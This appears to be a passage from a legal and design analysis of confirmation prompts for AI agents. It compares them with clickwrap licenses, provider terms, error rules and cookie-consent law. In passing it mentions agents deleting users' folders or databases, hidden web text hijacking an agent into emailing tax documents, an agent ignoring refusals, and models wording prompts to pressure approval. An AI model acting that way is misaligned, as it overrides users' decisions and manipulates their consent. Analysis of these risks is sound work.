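Both courts applied California law, so differences in state law can't explain why the outcomes differed. Uber's wording didn't quite match its button either, but the court thought the layout made the meaning clear. ClassPass could have fixed its second and third screens by adding a sentence saying that clicking the button meant accepting the terms. A company can therefore satisfy this part of the test without getting any more customers to read the terms.

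The law is still unsettled. Less than two months after *Chabolla*, the same court refused to enforce the terms of another website, JustAnswer. Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements* notes that one of the judges urged the court to revisit its earlier decisions. Goldman's *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation?* (2026) presents a later case over unredeemable ClassPass credits as a departure from the stricter approach.

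Courts routinely enforce clickwrap, where the user clicks to accept terms presented on the screen, but usually reject browsewrap, where merely using a site supposedly counts as acceptance. Uber and ClassPass used sign-in wrap, an intermediate form that links to the terms and treats signing up as agreement. Goldman (2025), in *The Ninth Circuit Has a Lot to Say About Online Contract Formation*, wants to abandon these labels because courts ask the same questions about notice and assent whichever label they choose.

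All three disputes were about arbitration. The ruling against Meyer helped determine who would hear his complaint, not whether Uber had fixed prices. A user of an AI agent could likewise be bound by the provider's terms and still have a good claim for a loss.

The cases also show what a company needs to prove. An Uber engineer used company records to establish when and how Meyer registered, and supplied screenshots of what he would have seen. A provider relying on a user's approval would presumably also need to show what the prompt looked like. A log that records the time and the answer but omits the command, as Claude Code's exported logs do by default, would not be enough.

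### How many people read the terms

Hardly anyone reads software licenses before buying. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) followed the web browsing of 45,091 households for a month, including their visits to 66 companies that sold software online. Only 0.1% to 0.2% of shoppers opened the license for at least one second. The final version (Bakos et al., 2014), which covers 90 companies, reports the same rate. Most of those who opened a license read only a small part of it.

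These figures cover licenses that shoppers could look up on the companies' websites. Some buyers may have read the license when they installed the software, but other data suggest that few did. MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* examined logs from about 2,500 people installing consumer software. They spent a median of six seconds on the license screen, although reading the license would have taken at least two minutes.

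Some economists have defended unread contracts by arguing that a minority of careful readers protects everyone else. If sellers can't tell who reads the terms, they have to offer everyone terms good enough to keep the readers. In one numerical example from this literature, the argument works if a third of buyers are informed. Bakos and colleagues found far fewer readers than that. They estimated that a software company would do better to lose all the buyers who read its license than to add maintenance and support to it. They caution that a company's concern for its reputation could still keep its terms reasonable.

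Careful readers of agent prompts can do even less to protect other people than careful readers of licenses can. Every customer gets the same license, so a clause that one reader gets removed is removed for everyone. But a user who refuses to let an agent delete a folder saves only that folder, unless they also report the problem and the provider fixes the agent.

Accepting licenses without reading them may also affect how people respond to other requests. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested variations of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, using response times and visits to the help page to distinguish considered answers from automatic ones. People were more likely to accept without thinking when the dialog looked more like a software license. Polite wording and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary made them less likely to consent.

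They suggest that years of license screens had trained people to accept. But the experiment varied the dialog, not how many licenses people had seen before, so it is stronger evidence that appearance affects acceptance than that past training is the reason. Some users may have accepted the license-like version because they assumed they had no choice, since refusing a license usually ends the installation. Under either explanation, an approval prompt that resembles a license screen is likely to get more automatic approvals. This fits the later finding that people used to routine notifications pay less attention to a new warning that resembles those notifications.

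Rewording a familiar dialog may not help much. *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (Machuletz and Böhme, 2019) cites an experiment in which varying the length of Facebook's login permission request made no difference. The experiment's researchers attributed this to habit.

### A license screen compared with an agent prompt

| | Clickwrap screen | Agent prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Usually once, at sign-up or installation | Up to hundreds of times in a session |
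| Specificity | General rules for disputes that may never happen | One action, about to happen |
| Length | Often many pages | Often one line, sometimes a whole script |
| Chance to refuse | The user gives up the product | The user gives up one action and keeps the agent |
| What is at stake | Legal rights, such as suing in court | A particular file, message or payment |
| Who wrote the text | The company's lawyers, in advance | The company designs the box, but the model writes the command |

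Clickwrap most resembles per-action confirmation when people click reflexively. People who spend six seconds on a license behave much like the testers who approved 86% of Anthropic's dangerous commands. In both cases, the click also leaves a record the company can use later.

A user can refuse a single deletion that an agent proposes, but a customer who dislikes an arbitration clause can't cross it out of the license. Reading a prompt can therefore be worthwhile in a way that reading a license seldom is. For the same reason, a court could reasonably give more weight to approval of a named deletion than to acceptance of twenty pages of terms.

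That reasoning depends on the prompt disclosing what will happen. Even a long license states the rights the customer is giving up, but "Run python3 setup.py" doesn't state what the script will do. A user could compare the hidden script to Netscape's license, which was out of sight below the button. The provider could answer that a clear link to the script is like Uber's link to its terms, which the court considered sufficient although Meyer didn't recall seeing it. Neither case settles the question, because both were about contract terms, not the effects of a command.

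Who wrote the text could also matter. A provider's lawyers know what is in its license, but usually nobody at the provider has seen the command a model writes for a particular user. If malicious text has taken over the agent, an attacker may have shaped the request. The provider would then be relying on the user's agreement to something the provider had never reviewed.

A prompt to run a command doesn't normally include terms about who bears the loss if the command goes wrong. Under the test in *Chabolla*, a click counts as acceptance of terms only if the site explicitly tells the user that clicking means accepting them. By that reasoning, clicking "approve" authorizes the command but doesn't create a promise to bear the loss. The provider would have to find such a promise in the terms the user accepted at sign-up, or argue that the user was careless.

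Purchases are different because approving an order can create a contract with the shop. Rida (2025) describes the process in which an agent fills a shopping cart and waits for the user's explicit "yes" as classic online contracting in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* In Rida's account of European law, an agent that exceeds clear instructions generally doesn't bind its user. But a user who approved the exact order would find it much harder to argue that the agent had exceeded them.

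### Undoing a mistaken transaction

Contract law lets some people who click by mistake get out of the agreement. Section 10 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) deals with errors. The act is a model law that 49 American states have enacted, according to Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code*.

Suppose a customer wants one mug, types 100 and sends the order to a shop's automated checkout. The Massachusetts law in Counsel Stack's *Massachusetts Statutes* lets an individual undo the effect of such an error if the other side's "electronic agent", a term that includes ordinary checkout software, gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. Minnesota's version (State of Minnesota, 2000) also requires that the customer promptly report the mistake, take reasonable steps to return the goods and not have used or benefited from them.

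A shop can avoid this by adding a screen that shows "100 mugs" and lets the customer change the number before paying. Customers who notice the error will correct it, and those who click past it lose the right to cancel under this rule. The screen prevents some mistakes and shifts the cost of the others to the customer. An opportunity to correct the error is enough under the rule, whether or not customers usually take it, although a court might decide that an unreadable screen offers no real opportunity.

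Stern and Greenwood see a second advantage for companies that provide AI shopping agents. A customer who could have corrected an order but didn't has arguably ratified it, meaning they adopted it as their own. With a confirmation prompt before payment, the provider could make that argument.

A company can't get the same result by putting a waiver in its terms. Under Minnesota's version, the parties may not vary this rule by agreement, and Stern and Greenwood conclude that it applies despite any disclaimers a provider adds. The restriction makes sense because so few people read licenses that sellers could add a waiver to their standard terms and almost no customer would know. To escape the rule, sellers have to give people a chance to correct the mistake.

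Once they do, the special rule doesn't apply, and Minnesota's version leaves the outcome to other law, including the law of mistake, and to the parties' contract. Stern and Greenwood give the example of an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer whose conference is in Paris, Texas. To get out of the contract on the ground of mistake, the customer would have to show, among other things, that they didn't bear the risk of the error. That would be harder if they had approved a booking that clearly said "France".

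Section 10 has a separate rule for error checks that both sides have agreed to use. Under the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, if one side follows the agreed procedure and the other doesn't, the side that followed it can undo an error that the procedure would have caught. For instance, if a customer agreed with a shop to confirm large orders by code and then skipped that step, the shop might have a reason to cancel.

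It is uncertain how well these rules fit AI agents. The main rule covers an error "made by the individual" when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, cite a journalist's account of an OpenAI agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs. If the journalist's instructions were clear, the agent made the error, not the journalist. A court would also have to decide whether the agent belonged to the journalist or to "another person", and whether a mistake in dealing with OpenAI's software could undo a contract with the shop. Stern and Greenwood think the rule can cover the agent's own mistakes, but they call its implications "largely untested".

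Desai and Riedl propose that agents explain their actions so that users can prevent or reverse mistakes. An explanation would give users a better opportunity to correct an error than a bare "approve" button does. But section 10 would do little for a programmer whose agent had deleted a folder, because it deals with errors in records sent between the parties to a transaction, and canceling a transaction wouldn't bring the folder back.

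## What agent providers' terms make the user responsible for

People who validly accept an agent provider's terms usually take responsibility for whatever the agent later does for them, whether or not it asks before acting. This weakens the argument that confirmation prompts mainly shift losses to users, because the terms have already shifted most of those losses before the first prompt appears.

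### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Section 14 of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026, November 13 version) covers dots and similar features. Users decide what access, authority and instructions to give a dot, and they are responsible for the actions it takes and the content it shares on their behalf. They must oversee it in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences, which includes setting limits and reviewing actions and messages. They are also responsible for purchases, and must monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider.

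None of the three paragraphs mentions approval, so the user is responsible for an embarrassing email sent by a dot whether they approved it or had let the dot send messages without asking. OpenAI also doesn't define suitable oversight, and answering every prompt doesn't necessarily fulfill that duty. Someone who approves 300 requests by reflex may have failed to review the dot's actions.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make individual users responsible for "all Actions", a term that includes manipulating software and interacting with other systems. Anthropic warns that actions may contain errors or not work as the user intended, and tells users not to rely on them without independently confirming their accuracy. This is reasonable advice for a factual answer, which a user can check before using, but it works poorly for a deletion, because the files are already gone by the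 time there is a result to check. A prompt before the deletion may be the user's only chance to follow this advice.

Users can also recover very little under these terms. Anthropic excludes liability even for direct losses, as far as the law allows, and limits its total liability to $100 or the user's last six months of fees, whichever is greater. Google's limit is $200 or twelve months of fees, according to Loyal Agents' *Express disclaimer*, which compares the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as they stood in April 2026. Google's terms date from May 2024, before most of today's agents existed, and cover its services generally.

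Loyal Agents, a project that wants providers to accept defined duties toward users, found that all four companies placed the risk on the user without accepting such duties, and that paying for a subscription made no material difference. These duties could include asking for confirmation. If a provider promised to ask before deleting anything, a user whose agent deleted a folder without asking could complain of a broken promise. Without that promise, the confirmation prompt is a product feature that the provider can change or remove.

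### Cursor's rules for approved and automatic actions

Cursor's terms are a better test of the liability argument because they deal separately with code that runs without confirmation. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and has since renamed its code editor Grok Build (AlternativeTo, *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build*, 2026). The clauses below are from the September version of Cursor's *Terms of Service*, which predates the renaming.

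Clause 1.4 of Cursor's terms makes users responsible for evaluating the software's suggestions and for "bearing all risks" of using them. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that Cursor added the warning about risks in June 2025. Under clause 1.7, users who turn on a feature that runs suggested code without review accept all the risks of running that code, including lost data, and are solely responsible for the results. They must also make sure that suitable safeguards, testing and monitoring are in place.

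If a command wipes a company's database, a programmer who approved it bears the loss under clause 1.4 of Cursor's terms. A programmer who had turned on automatic execution, and so never saw a prompt, bears the same loss under clause 1.7 and has extra duties. Cursor therefore does not depend on approvals to shift losses to users.

Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms*, which cover an agent that can run code, send messages and make phone calls, go further. As of November 2026, customers are solely responsible for everything Grok Bot does, whether or not they "intended, anticipated, or authorized" it, except for losses directly caused by the provider's gross negligence or willful misconduct. The terms describe approval controls as "aids only" and disclaim liability for any action the controls fail to prevent. Customers must still use appropriate human review before the agent deletes data, makes payments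 or contacts outsiders.

The wording of these terms divides responsibility between user and provider as follows:

| Terms | User approved the action | A setting let it run without a prompt | User authorized it in neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, dots | User | User | Unclear, since section 14 covers actions on the user's behalf |
| Anthropic, consumer products | User | User | Arguable, since "Actions" are those taken on the user's behalf and based on the user's inputs |
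| Cursor, code editor | User | User, who must also provide safeguards | No specific rule |
| Cursor, Grok Bot | Customer, with the exception above | Customer, with the exception above | Customer, with the exception above |

In every row, the same party bears the loss in the first two columns. An approval could make a difference mainly in the last column, where the user disputes having authorized the action at all.

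### A duty to check that leaves no record

Other coding tools have similar terms. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, examined fourteen policy documents for nine tools, as they stood in February. Two researchers read them independently and compared how they dealt with ownership, responsibility, data and delegated work. Providers generally gave users the rights to the generated code and made them responsible for its correctness and legality. Treude thinks this made sense when a programmer closely supervised an assistant, but makes less sense as agents carry out long tasks on their own. The documents treated whatever an agent did as an extension of what its user intended.

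The providers differed more in how much legal risk they passed on to users. Replit, for example, required users to compensate it for losses from their use of its platform, while Anthropic relied on its liability limit. Treude also found that product screens and developer guides rarely mention these duties, so a programmer may see them only when opening an account.

Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, asked whether anything in the products shows that users carried out these duties. They collected 121 items, including eighteen policy documents from seven providers and the product documentation for four coding agents: GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. They followed a piece of work through nine steps, from assigning a task to putting the finished code into use, and noted the information in each source about who may act, who must check and what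 record remains.

GitHub's terms for individual users, effective April 2026, make them responsible for reviewing, testing and validating an AI feature's output before using it. Farrag and Saber found no such duty in the three documents for large business customers that they searched, although other law might still impose one. When Copilot's agent finishes a task, it opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add its changes to the project. By default, GitHub won't run the project's automated workflows on those changes until someone with the right access clicks a button, which they can do without reading the changes.

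The record doesn't distinguish between those two people. GitHub's audit log shows that someone submitted a review, but not whether they approved the change or only commented, or what they looked at. The entry disappears after 180 days. Farrag and Saber found that the documentation for all four products describes records of actions, but they found no record that a user had carried out the check the terms require.

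Cursor's terms make users responsible for evaluating suggestions, but Cursor also offers a product that evaluates low-risk pull requests itself and approves them, up to a risk level the user has set. The user remains responsible even when the software does the evaluation. Farrag and Saber found nothing in the documented records to distinguish such an approval from one based on a person's judgment.

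The contracts don't help connect a duty to a particular click. Farrag and Saber searched all eighteen policy documents for words naming the nine steps and found 70 uses, none of which referred to the steps themselves. "Approval", for instance, meant approving things such as a legal settlement or a payment method.

The missing record may not be missing, because the researchers studied documentation, and a product may keep records that its maker doesn't describe. Other readers also disproved five of the researchers' eight specific claims that something was undocumented. Two people's readings supported the broader finding about the duty to check, but Farrag and Saber suggest weighing that finding against the error rate.

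A per-action confirmation can leave a fuller record than a GitHub review, because it can show the user's answer as well as the time, but it doesn't prove that the user read the request either. This hurts users more than providers, because a careful user can't prove they checked the request and terms like these don't require the provider to prove otherwise.

### What the click adds

The earlier example assumed that a provider paid half of all losses when no prompt appeared and nothing for losses from actions the user had approved. Terms like Anthropic's lead to a different result. Suppose a user pays $20 a month and an agent proposes the same ten harmful deletions, at $300 each. Without prompts, the losses total $3,000. Even if a court held Anthropic liable, its liability would be capped at six months of fees, or $120, so the user would bear at least $2,880. If prompts help the user stop four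 of the ten deletions, the losses fall to $1,800, and the user bears at most that amount.

Leaving aside the time spent on prompts, the user gains from every dangerous action they catch, whereas in the earlier example they had to catch more than half for the prompts to be worthwhile. As long as these terms hold, a recorded approval barely changes who bears the loss, so responsibility transfer is close to zero. The contracts give little support to the critics' fifth premise, that financial loss depends on the record, because the account holder mostly bears the loss whether or not an approval was recorded.

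Even if the terms are unclear or a court won't enforce them, an approval can still be evidence that the user knew what was about to happen. That would count against them if the court considered whether they had been careless. The strength of this evidence depends on the prompt. Approving "delete the folder Photos" shows much more knowledge than approving "python3 setup.py".

The click may matter more as evidence that the user authorized the action. If hidden text on a web page made a dot email its user's tax documents to a stranger, the user could argue that the dot was acting for the attacker, so section 14 doesn't apply. That argument would be much harder to make if the user had approved the email. The provider of Grok Bot needs this evidence less, because its terms also cover unauthorized actions. A recorded approval is therefore most useful to a provider whose terms don't settle whether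 the user is responsible for such actions.

A log that includes the exact request can also settle what the user agreed to, which can help either side. It might show that the user approved deleting an entire folder when they remember approving only the old drafts, or that the agent deleted a different folder from the one in the prompt.

A recorded refusal should be even better evidence for users such as Salerno and colleagues' interviewee, whose refusals didn't stop Codex. Grok Bot's terms appear to leave the customer with the loss when the approval control fails to prevent an action, even one the user had just refused. The customer's best argument would probably be that gross negligence caused the software to ignore the refusal.

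Providers could make who pays for a loss depend on how the user responds to a safeguard, as OpenAI already does for a different risk. It promises to protect business customers against claims that output infringes someone's intellectual property, but not if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features. A similar promise for agents might cover losses from actions the user reviewed, but not from actions that ran after the user switched prompts off, so clicking "approve" would protect the user. Section 14 contains no such promise.

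### Injured outsiders and unfair terms

A contract between a user and a provider can't take away the rights of someone who never agreed to it. If an agent emails a colleague's medical details to the wrong address, the colleague can bring whatever claim the law allows against the user, the provider or both.

The provider may still try to recover the money from the user. Anthropic requires users to reimburse it for losses arising from their use of the agent's actions. If the colleague won $5,000 from Anthropic, the company could demand that sum from the user, but it would still have to pay the colleague if the user had no money. Cursor's general terms are narrower, requiring users to cover claims connected with misuse of the service, breaches of the terms or the law, and submitted material that infringes other people's rights.

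Consumer law can also override terms the user has accepted. Under a 1993 EU directive, a standard term that the consumer couldn't negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract normally remains in force. American courts can refuse to enforce terms they consider unconscionable, and product liability law may prevent a maker from excluding liability for defects.

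Anthropic and Cursor acknowledge in their terms that some jurisdictions don't allow certain disclaimers, so parts of their own may not apply. A separate version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* covers consumers in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It defines consumers as people acting wholly or mainly outside their trade or business. That would usually include someone whose agent orders the wrong dinner, but not a programmer whose agent deletes an employer's database.

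The best contractual argument for critics of prompts may be that prompts could help providers defend terms that make users bear every loss. Such a term looks harsher if users had no chance to stop the action, and a provider that showed a prompt can tell a court that they had one. A consumer could reply that people in Anthropic's own test refused only about one in seven clearly dangerous commands, so prompts work too rarely to make the term much fairer.

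## Cookie banners and when consent obtained by design is invalid

Under contract law, a click can bind someone who read nothing. European privacy law is stricter, and a click on "Accept all cookies" may not be valid consent if the website designed the screen to steer users into it. People who compare agent prompts to cookie banners usually mean that users click through both without reading. The law on banners raises the further possibility that a click shouldn't count as consent when the design steered the user into it.

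A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's device, often so that advertisers can recognize the same person on other sites. Since a 2009 amendment, the EU's ePrivacy Directive has required consent before a company stores or reads information on someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person requested. Lawmakers wanted people to decide who could track them, but each website designs its own consent request, and many earn more when visitors accept. Visitors also had to answer the same question on site after site when they had come to read something else. In 2020 guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities warned that people who see too many consent requests stop reading them, a problem they called "click fatigue".

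Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that companies turned cookie consent into an obstacle course, and that people's frustration then became an argument against privacy law. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, which reports on a workshop of 30 experts, concludes that asking for explicit consent to every decision an agent makes would probably fail, because cookie banners led to habituation instead of informed consent.

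### What counts as consent under the GDPR

The ePrivacy Directive takes its definition of consent from the GDPR, under which consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. People must be able to refuse without suffering for it, and agreeing to one use of their data doesn't cover other uses. They must show agreement by a statement or a clear action, so silence and inactivity don't count. The company must be able to prove that the person consented, and must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it.

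The EU's Court of Justice applied these conditions to a screen design in October 2019. The German company Planet49 had run an online prize draw with two checkboxes on the entry form. The box for allowing sponsors to contact the entrant was empty, but the box for allowing advertising cookies was already ticked. The court held that the pre-ticked box did not produce valid consent. Someone who leaves a tick in place may not have read the text beside it or even noticed the box, so nobody can tell whether they agreed. Clicking the button to enter the draw didn't show consent to the cookies either.

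The court also said that people must be able to easily work out what their consent will lead to. Planet49 therefore had to tell entrants how long the cookies would last and whether other companies could read them. An agent's confirmation prompt that shows only "python3 setup.py" would fail that test because it doesn't tell the user what the script will do.

A year later, the court considered records of consent in a case about the phone company Orange Romania. Orange had kept copies of customers' identity documents and relied on signed contracts stating that the customers had agreed to this. The court held that such a contract doesn't prove consent if the company's staff ticked the box before the customer signed. An approval log would have a similar weakness if the software selected "yes" before the user saw the prompt.

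### How layout changes the answer

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) tested banner designs on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Visitors responded most often when the banner appeared at the lower left. When the banner preselected the outside companies that wanted to set cookies, around 30% of phone users and 10% of desktop users accepted all of them. When visitors had to select the companies themselves, fewer than 0.1% accepted them all.

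Visitors' wishes are unlikely to have differed that much between the two banners. Many probably clicked whatever closed the banner, and the default determined whether that click counted as consent.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 popular British websites that used the most common consent tools. Only 11.8% met three minimum conditions: visitors had to act to give consent, rejecting was as easy as accepting, and no boxes were ticked in advance. In an experiment with only 40 people, removing the reject button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Whether the request blocked the page made no difference.

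In a typical group of 100 visitors, about 22 would accept cookies only because the reject button was on another screen. The website would record the same "yes" for them as for visitors who wanted the cookies.

In a study of 150 students, Machuletz and Böhme found that those who saw a highlighted "select all" button accepted cookies for more purposes than those who didn't. They were also worse at remembering what they had chosen and regretted it more often when reminded. Few agent studies ask users afterwards whether they still agree with what they approved, although measuring regret would help separate reflexive approvals from real ones.

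Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024) tested six cookie banners on 3,947 people in France for the country's data protection authority. Highlighting the option to decline substantially changed people's decisions, and the designs they saw first still influenced their answers when they later saw neutral banners. If this holds for agents, a product that steers users toward "yes" on harmless requests may make them more likely to approve a dangerous one.

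Some websites ignore a visitor's refusal. Bouhoula and colleagues (2024) examined 97,000 websites popular in the EU and estimated that 65.4% of those offering a way to reject cookies probably collected data after a visitor had refused. In September 2025 the French data protection authority fined the clothing retailer Shein €150 million, partly because its site placed cookies even after visitors clicked "Refuse all".

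These experiments measure how often people consent but don't test whether they are right to. Accepting an advertising cookie is largely a matter of personal preference, whereas an agent's request to delete the only copy of a folder usually has a correct answer. Layout could improve users' decisions about agents if it made them refuse dangerous requests in particular, but it could also make them refuse more requests of every kind, as some redesigned screens have done.

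### Laws against dark patterns

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into a choice they would not otherwise make. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article lets the European Commission issue guidelines on specific practices, such as repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made.

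Article 25 applies only to online platforms, however. These are services that store material from their users and distribute it to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces, so a coding agent on a programmer's computer doesn't qualify. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that Article 25 also excludes practices that the GDPR or the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices already covers. That directive applies to companies that sell agents to consumers, but regulators have to show that a particular design is unfair. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks existing consumer law often prohibits dark patterns already, but that proving this case by case has not stopped them.

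Under California's privacy law, "agreement obtained through use of dark patterns does not constitute consent", and neither does accepting broad terms of use. The state's regulations require symmetry, meaning that the more private choice can't take longer or be harder to make than the less private one. A banner that offers only "Accept all" and "More information" fails this test, as does one with a "yes" button that is larger or brighter than "no". In March 2025 the state's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because visitors to its website could allow all advertising cookies in one step but needed two to turn them off.

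Under California's regulations, a company's intent is one factor in deciding whether an interface is a dark pattern, but it isn't decisive. If a company knows that an interface impairs people's choices and does nothing, the interface may be a dark pattern even if that wasn't the intent. Applied to agents, that rule would count against a provider that saw users approving actions reflexively in its usage logs and changed nothing. But the consent rules in California's law apply to personal information, not to commands that delete files.

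American consumer law can also get people their money back. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, to settle Federal Trade Commission (FTC) claims that it had enrolled millions of people in Prime, its paid membership, without their consent and had made canceling difficult. Amazon must now provide a clear button for declining Prime, and the FTC said the button can no longer read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Amazon did not admit wrongdoing, and the settlement sets no precedent. Still, many customers were entitled to refunds even though they had clicked something and Amazon had the records.

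The FTC relied partly on a law about online subscriptions, which requires a seller to disclose the main terms and get express informed consent before charging. That law doesn't cover an agent's request to delete a folder. The FTC's general power over unfair practices is much wider, but it applies only if a practice causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

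A provider could argue that a prompt gave users a way to avoid the injury, and the FTC could respond by citing the low catch rate in Anthropic's test. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) notes that the FTC's cases against AI companies have so far targeted exaggerated marketing. It suggests that the FTC's dark-pattern cases could indicate how the agency will treat agents that favor their makers' interests.

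### Reforms under way in the EU

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the cookie rules in its Digital Omnibus package. The changes would let visitors refuse cookies with a single click and bar websites from asking again for the same purpose for at least six months. Browsers could eventually send a person's choice automatically, so they wouldn't have to answer on every site. This proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is already law. A year later the Commission again proposed changes to the ePrivacy Directive, in a directive that accompanies its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

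The Commission presented the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Parliament and the national governments had not yet taken positions as of 12 November, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. The rules would apply twelve months after the act enters into force. In some cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, cite a timetable under which the act would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

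Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces from online platforms to every trader with an online interface. An annex would ban ten dark patterns in all circumstances, including making refusal complicated and repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, adds two more that could easily turn up in an agent's confirmation prompt: presenting refusal as a mistake, and making the highlighted option look like the only one.

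The proposal also deals with agents directly in Article 26, which covers software that concludes contracts for consumers. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), users would have to choose, on first use, whether to confirm every contract, only some, or none. They could set their own criteria, such as a maximum price, and change their choice at any time. If they chose to confirm, the agent would have to show them key information before they committed, which Dolejš says includes the price and the seller's identity.

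A provider couldn't comply by offering all three options and then steering everyone to "none". *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that Article 29 bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the act's digital rules.

Using an agent would not waive any consumer rights, even if the user had turned confirmation off. EU consumers can already return most goods they buy online within fourteen days without giving a reason, so someone who approved the wrong blender could still send it back. Confirmation under these rules could prevent unwanted purchases without shifting much loss to the user. However, the right of return doesn't cover some purchases an agent might make, such as a hotel room for a fixed date.

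### Four prompt designs that might not produce consent

The cookie cases are most useful for judging the details of a prompt's design. Suppose a coding agent's prompt offers "Yes", "Yes, and don't ask again" and "No". The user can make a yes permanent but has to keep repeating a no. California's symmetry rule would forbid this imbalance in a request for personal data. Adding "No, and don't ask again" would remove it. The permanent yes also fits badly with the GDPR's requirement that consent be specific, especially if it covers every later command that starts with "python". A permanent yes that covers only the project's tests is easier to defend, because the user can foresee what it will allow.

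Repeated asking after a refusal can wear the user down. Participants in Yan's study who reviewed every action refused 60% of requests that went beyond the task. If an agent asked three times for each such action and the answers were independent, users would refuse all three requests only 0.6³, or about 22%, of the time. People who had refused once would probably be more likely to refuse again, so the drop would be smaller, but each repeated request would still give the agent another chance of approval.

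The ban on nagging needs adjusting for agents, however. A cookie banner repeats the same request, while an agent refused permission to delete a folder may suggest archiving it instead, which is a new and often better request. A six-month pause also wouldn't make sense for all deletions, since the user may want a different folder deleted tomorrow. A workable rule would stop the agent from seeking the same effect again in the same task, even with a different command, unless the user raised it.

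Consent may not be informed if the prompt describes the action vaguely. Users learn nothing about the consequences from "Allow the agent to continue?" and little more from "Run make clean", though a provider could add a report of the command's effects, as CAPER does. The model may also write part of the prompt. If it writes "Refusing will leave your project broken", that may be a fact, or it may be pressure to approve that no designer chose. Under California's treatment of intent, a company that knew its model pressured users this way would have to fix it.

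A prompt that opens with "Yes" already selected resembles the pre-ticked box in Planet49, except that the user still has to press Enter. But if the prompt appears while the user is typing, it may register a keystroke meant for something else, and the log would then contain an approval the user never intended. A prompt that approved the action after thirty seconds without an answer would be a clearer case, since silence isn't consent under the GDPR. For a deletion or a payment, a provider could avoid both problems by preselecting no answer and treating silence as a refusal.

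### Which prompts the rules reach

Most of these laws wouldn't apply directly to a typical coding prompt, even if its design were as bad as the worst cookie banner.

| Rule | Where it plausibly applies | Where it probably doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR consent | A request to use personal data when the provider relies on consent | Approval to run tests or delete a folder |
| ePrivacy Directive | Reading files on the user's device for the provider's own purposes | Reading files needed for the task the user requested |
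| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Some prompts on a marketplace or social network | An agent in a programmer's command line |
| California's consent rule | Consent to uses of personal information that the state's privacy law regulates | Approval of commands or ordinary purchases |
| FTC power over unfair practices | A misleading prompt that causes substantial harm | Harm that users could reasonably have avoided |
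| Digital Fairness Act, if adopted | Manipulative prompts in consumer products, and purchases by agents | Agents that people use for their jobs |

Consent is only one of the GDPR's legal grounds for using personal data, so its consent rules don't apply to everything an agent does. When a user asks an agent to send an email, the provider can usually rely on its contract with the user. The GDPR has no contract exception for health data, however, so a provider whose agent sorts someone's medical letters may need explicit consent.

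Invalid consent also has limited consequences. A company that obtains consent to tracking through a dark pattern loses its permission to use the data and may face a fine. The GDPR lets the person claim compensation for any damage the breach causes. These rules don't automatically determine who pays when an AI agent deletes a folder. But a user could use the same reasoning to argue that if a prompt was designed to extract their approval, that approval is weak evidence that they knew of the danger or accepted it.

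### Whose interest the click serves

Websites use cookie banners to request consent for something they want and the visitor usually doesn't need, whereas an agent normally asks for permission to do something its user has requested. The ePrivacy Directive already makes this distinction by not requiring consent for whatever is strictly necessary to provide a requested service.

A high approval rate means different things for cookie banners and agent prompts. If most visitors accept tracking only when the reject button is missing, the layout has produced their consent. When Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, most of those approvals are probably for steps they wanted. A programmer who rejects a command may also stall the job, whereas a visitor who rejects advertising cookies can usually still read the article. Making the accept and reject buttons equally prominent is a sensible remedy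 for a banner, but it won't help an agent's user who can't tell what the command does.

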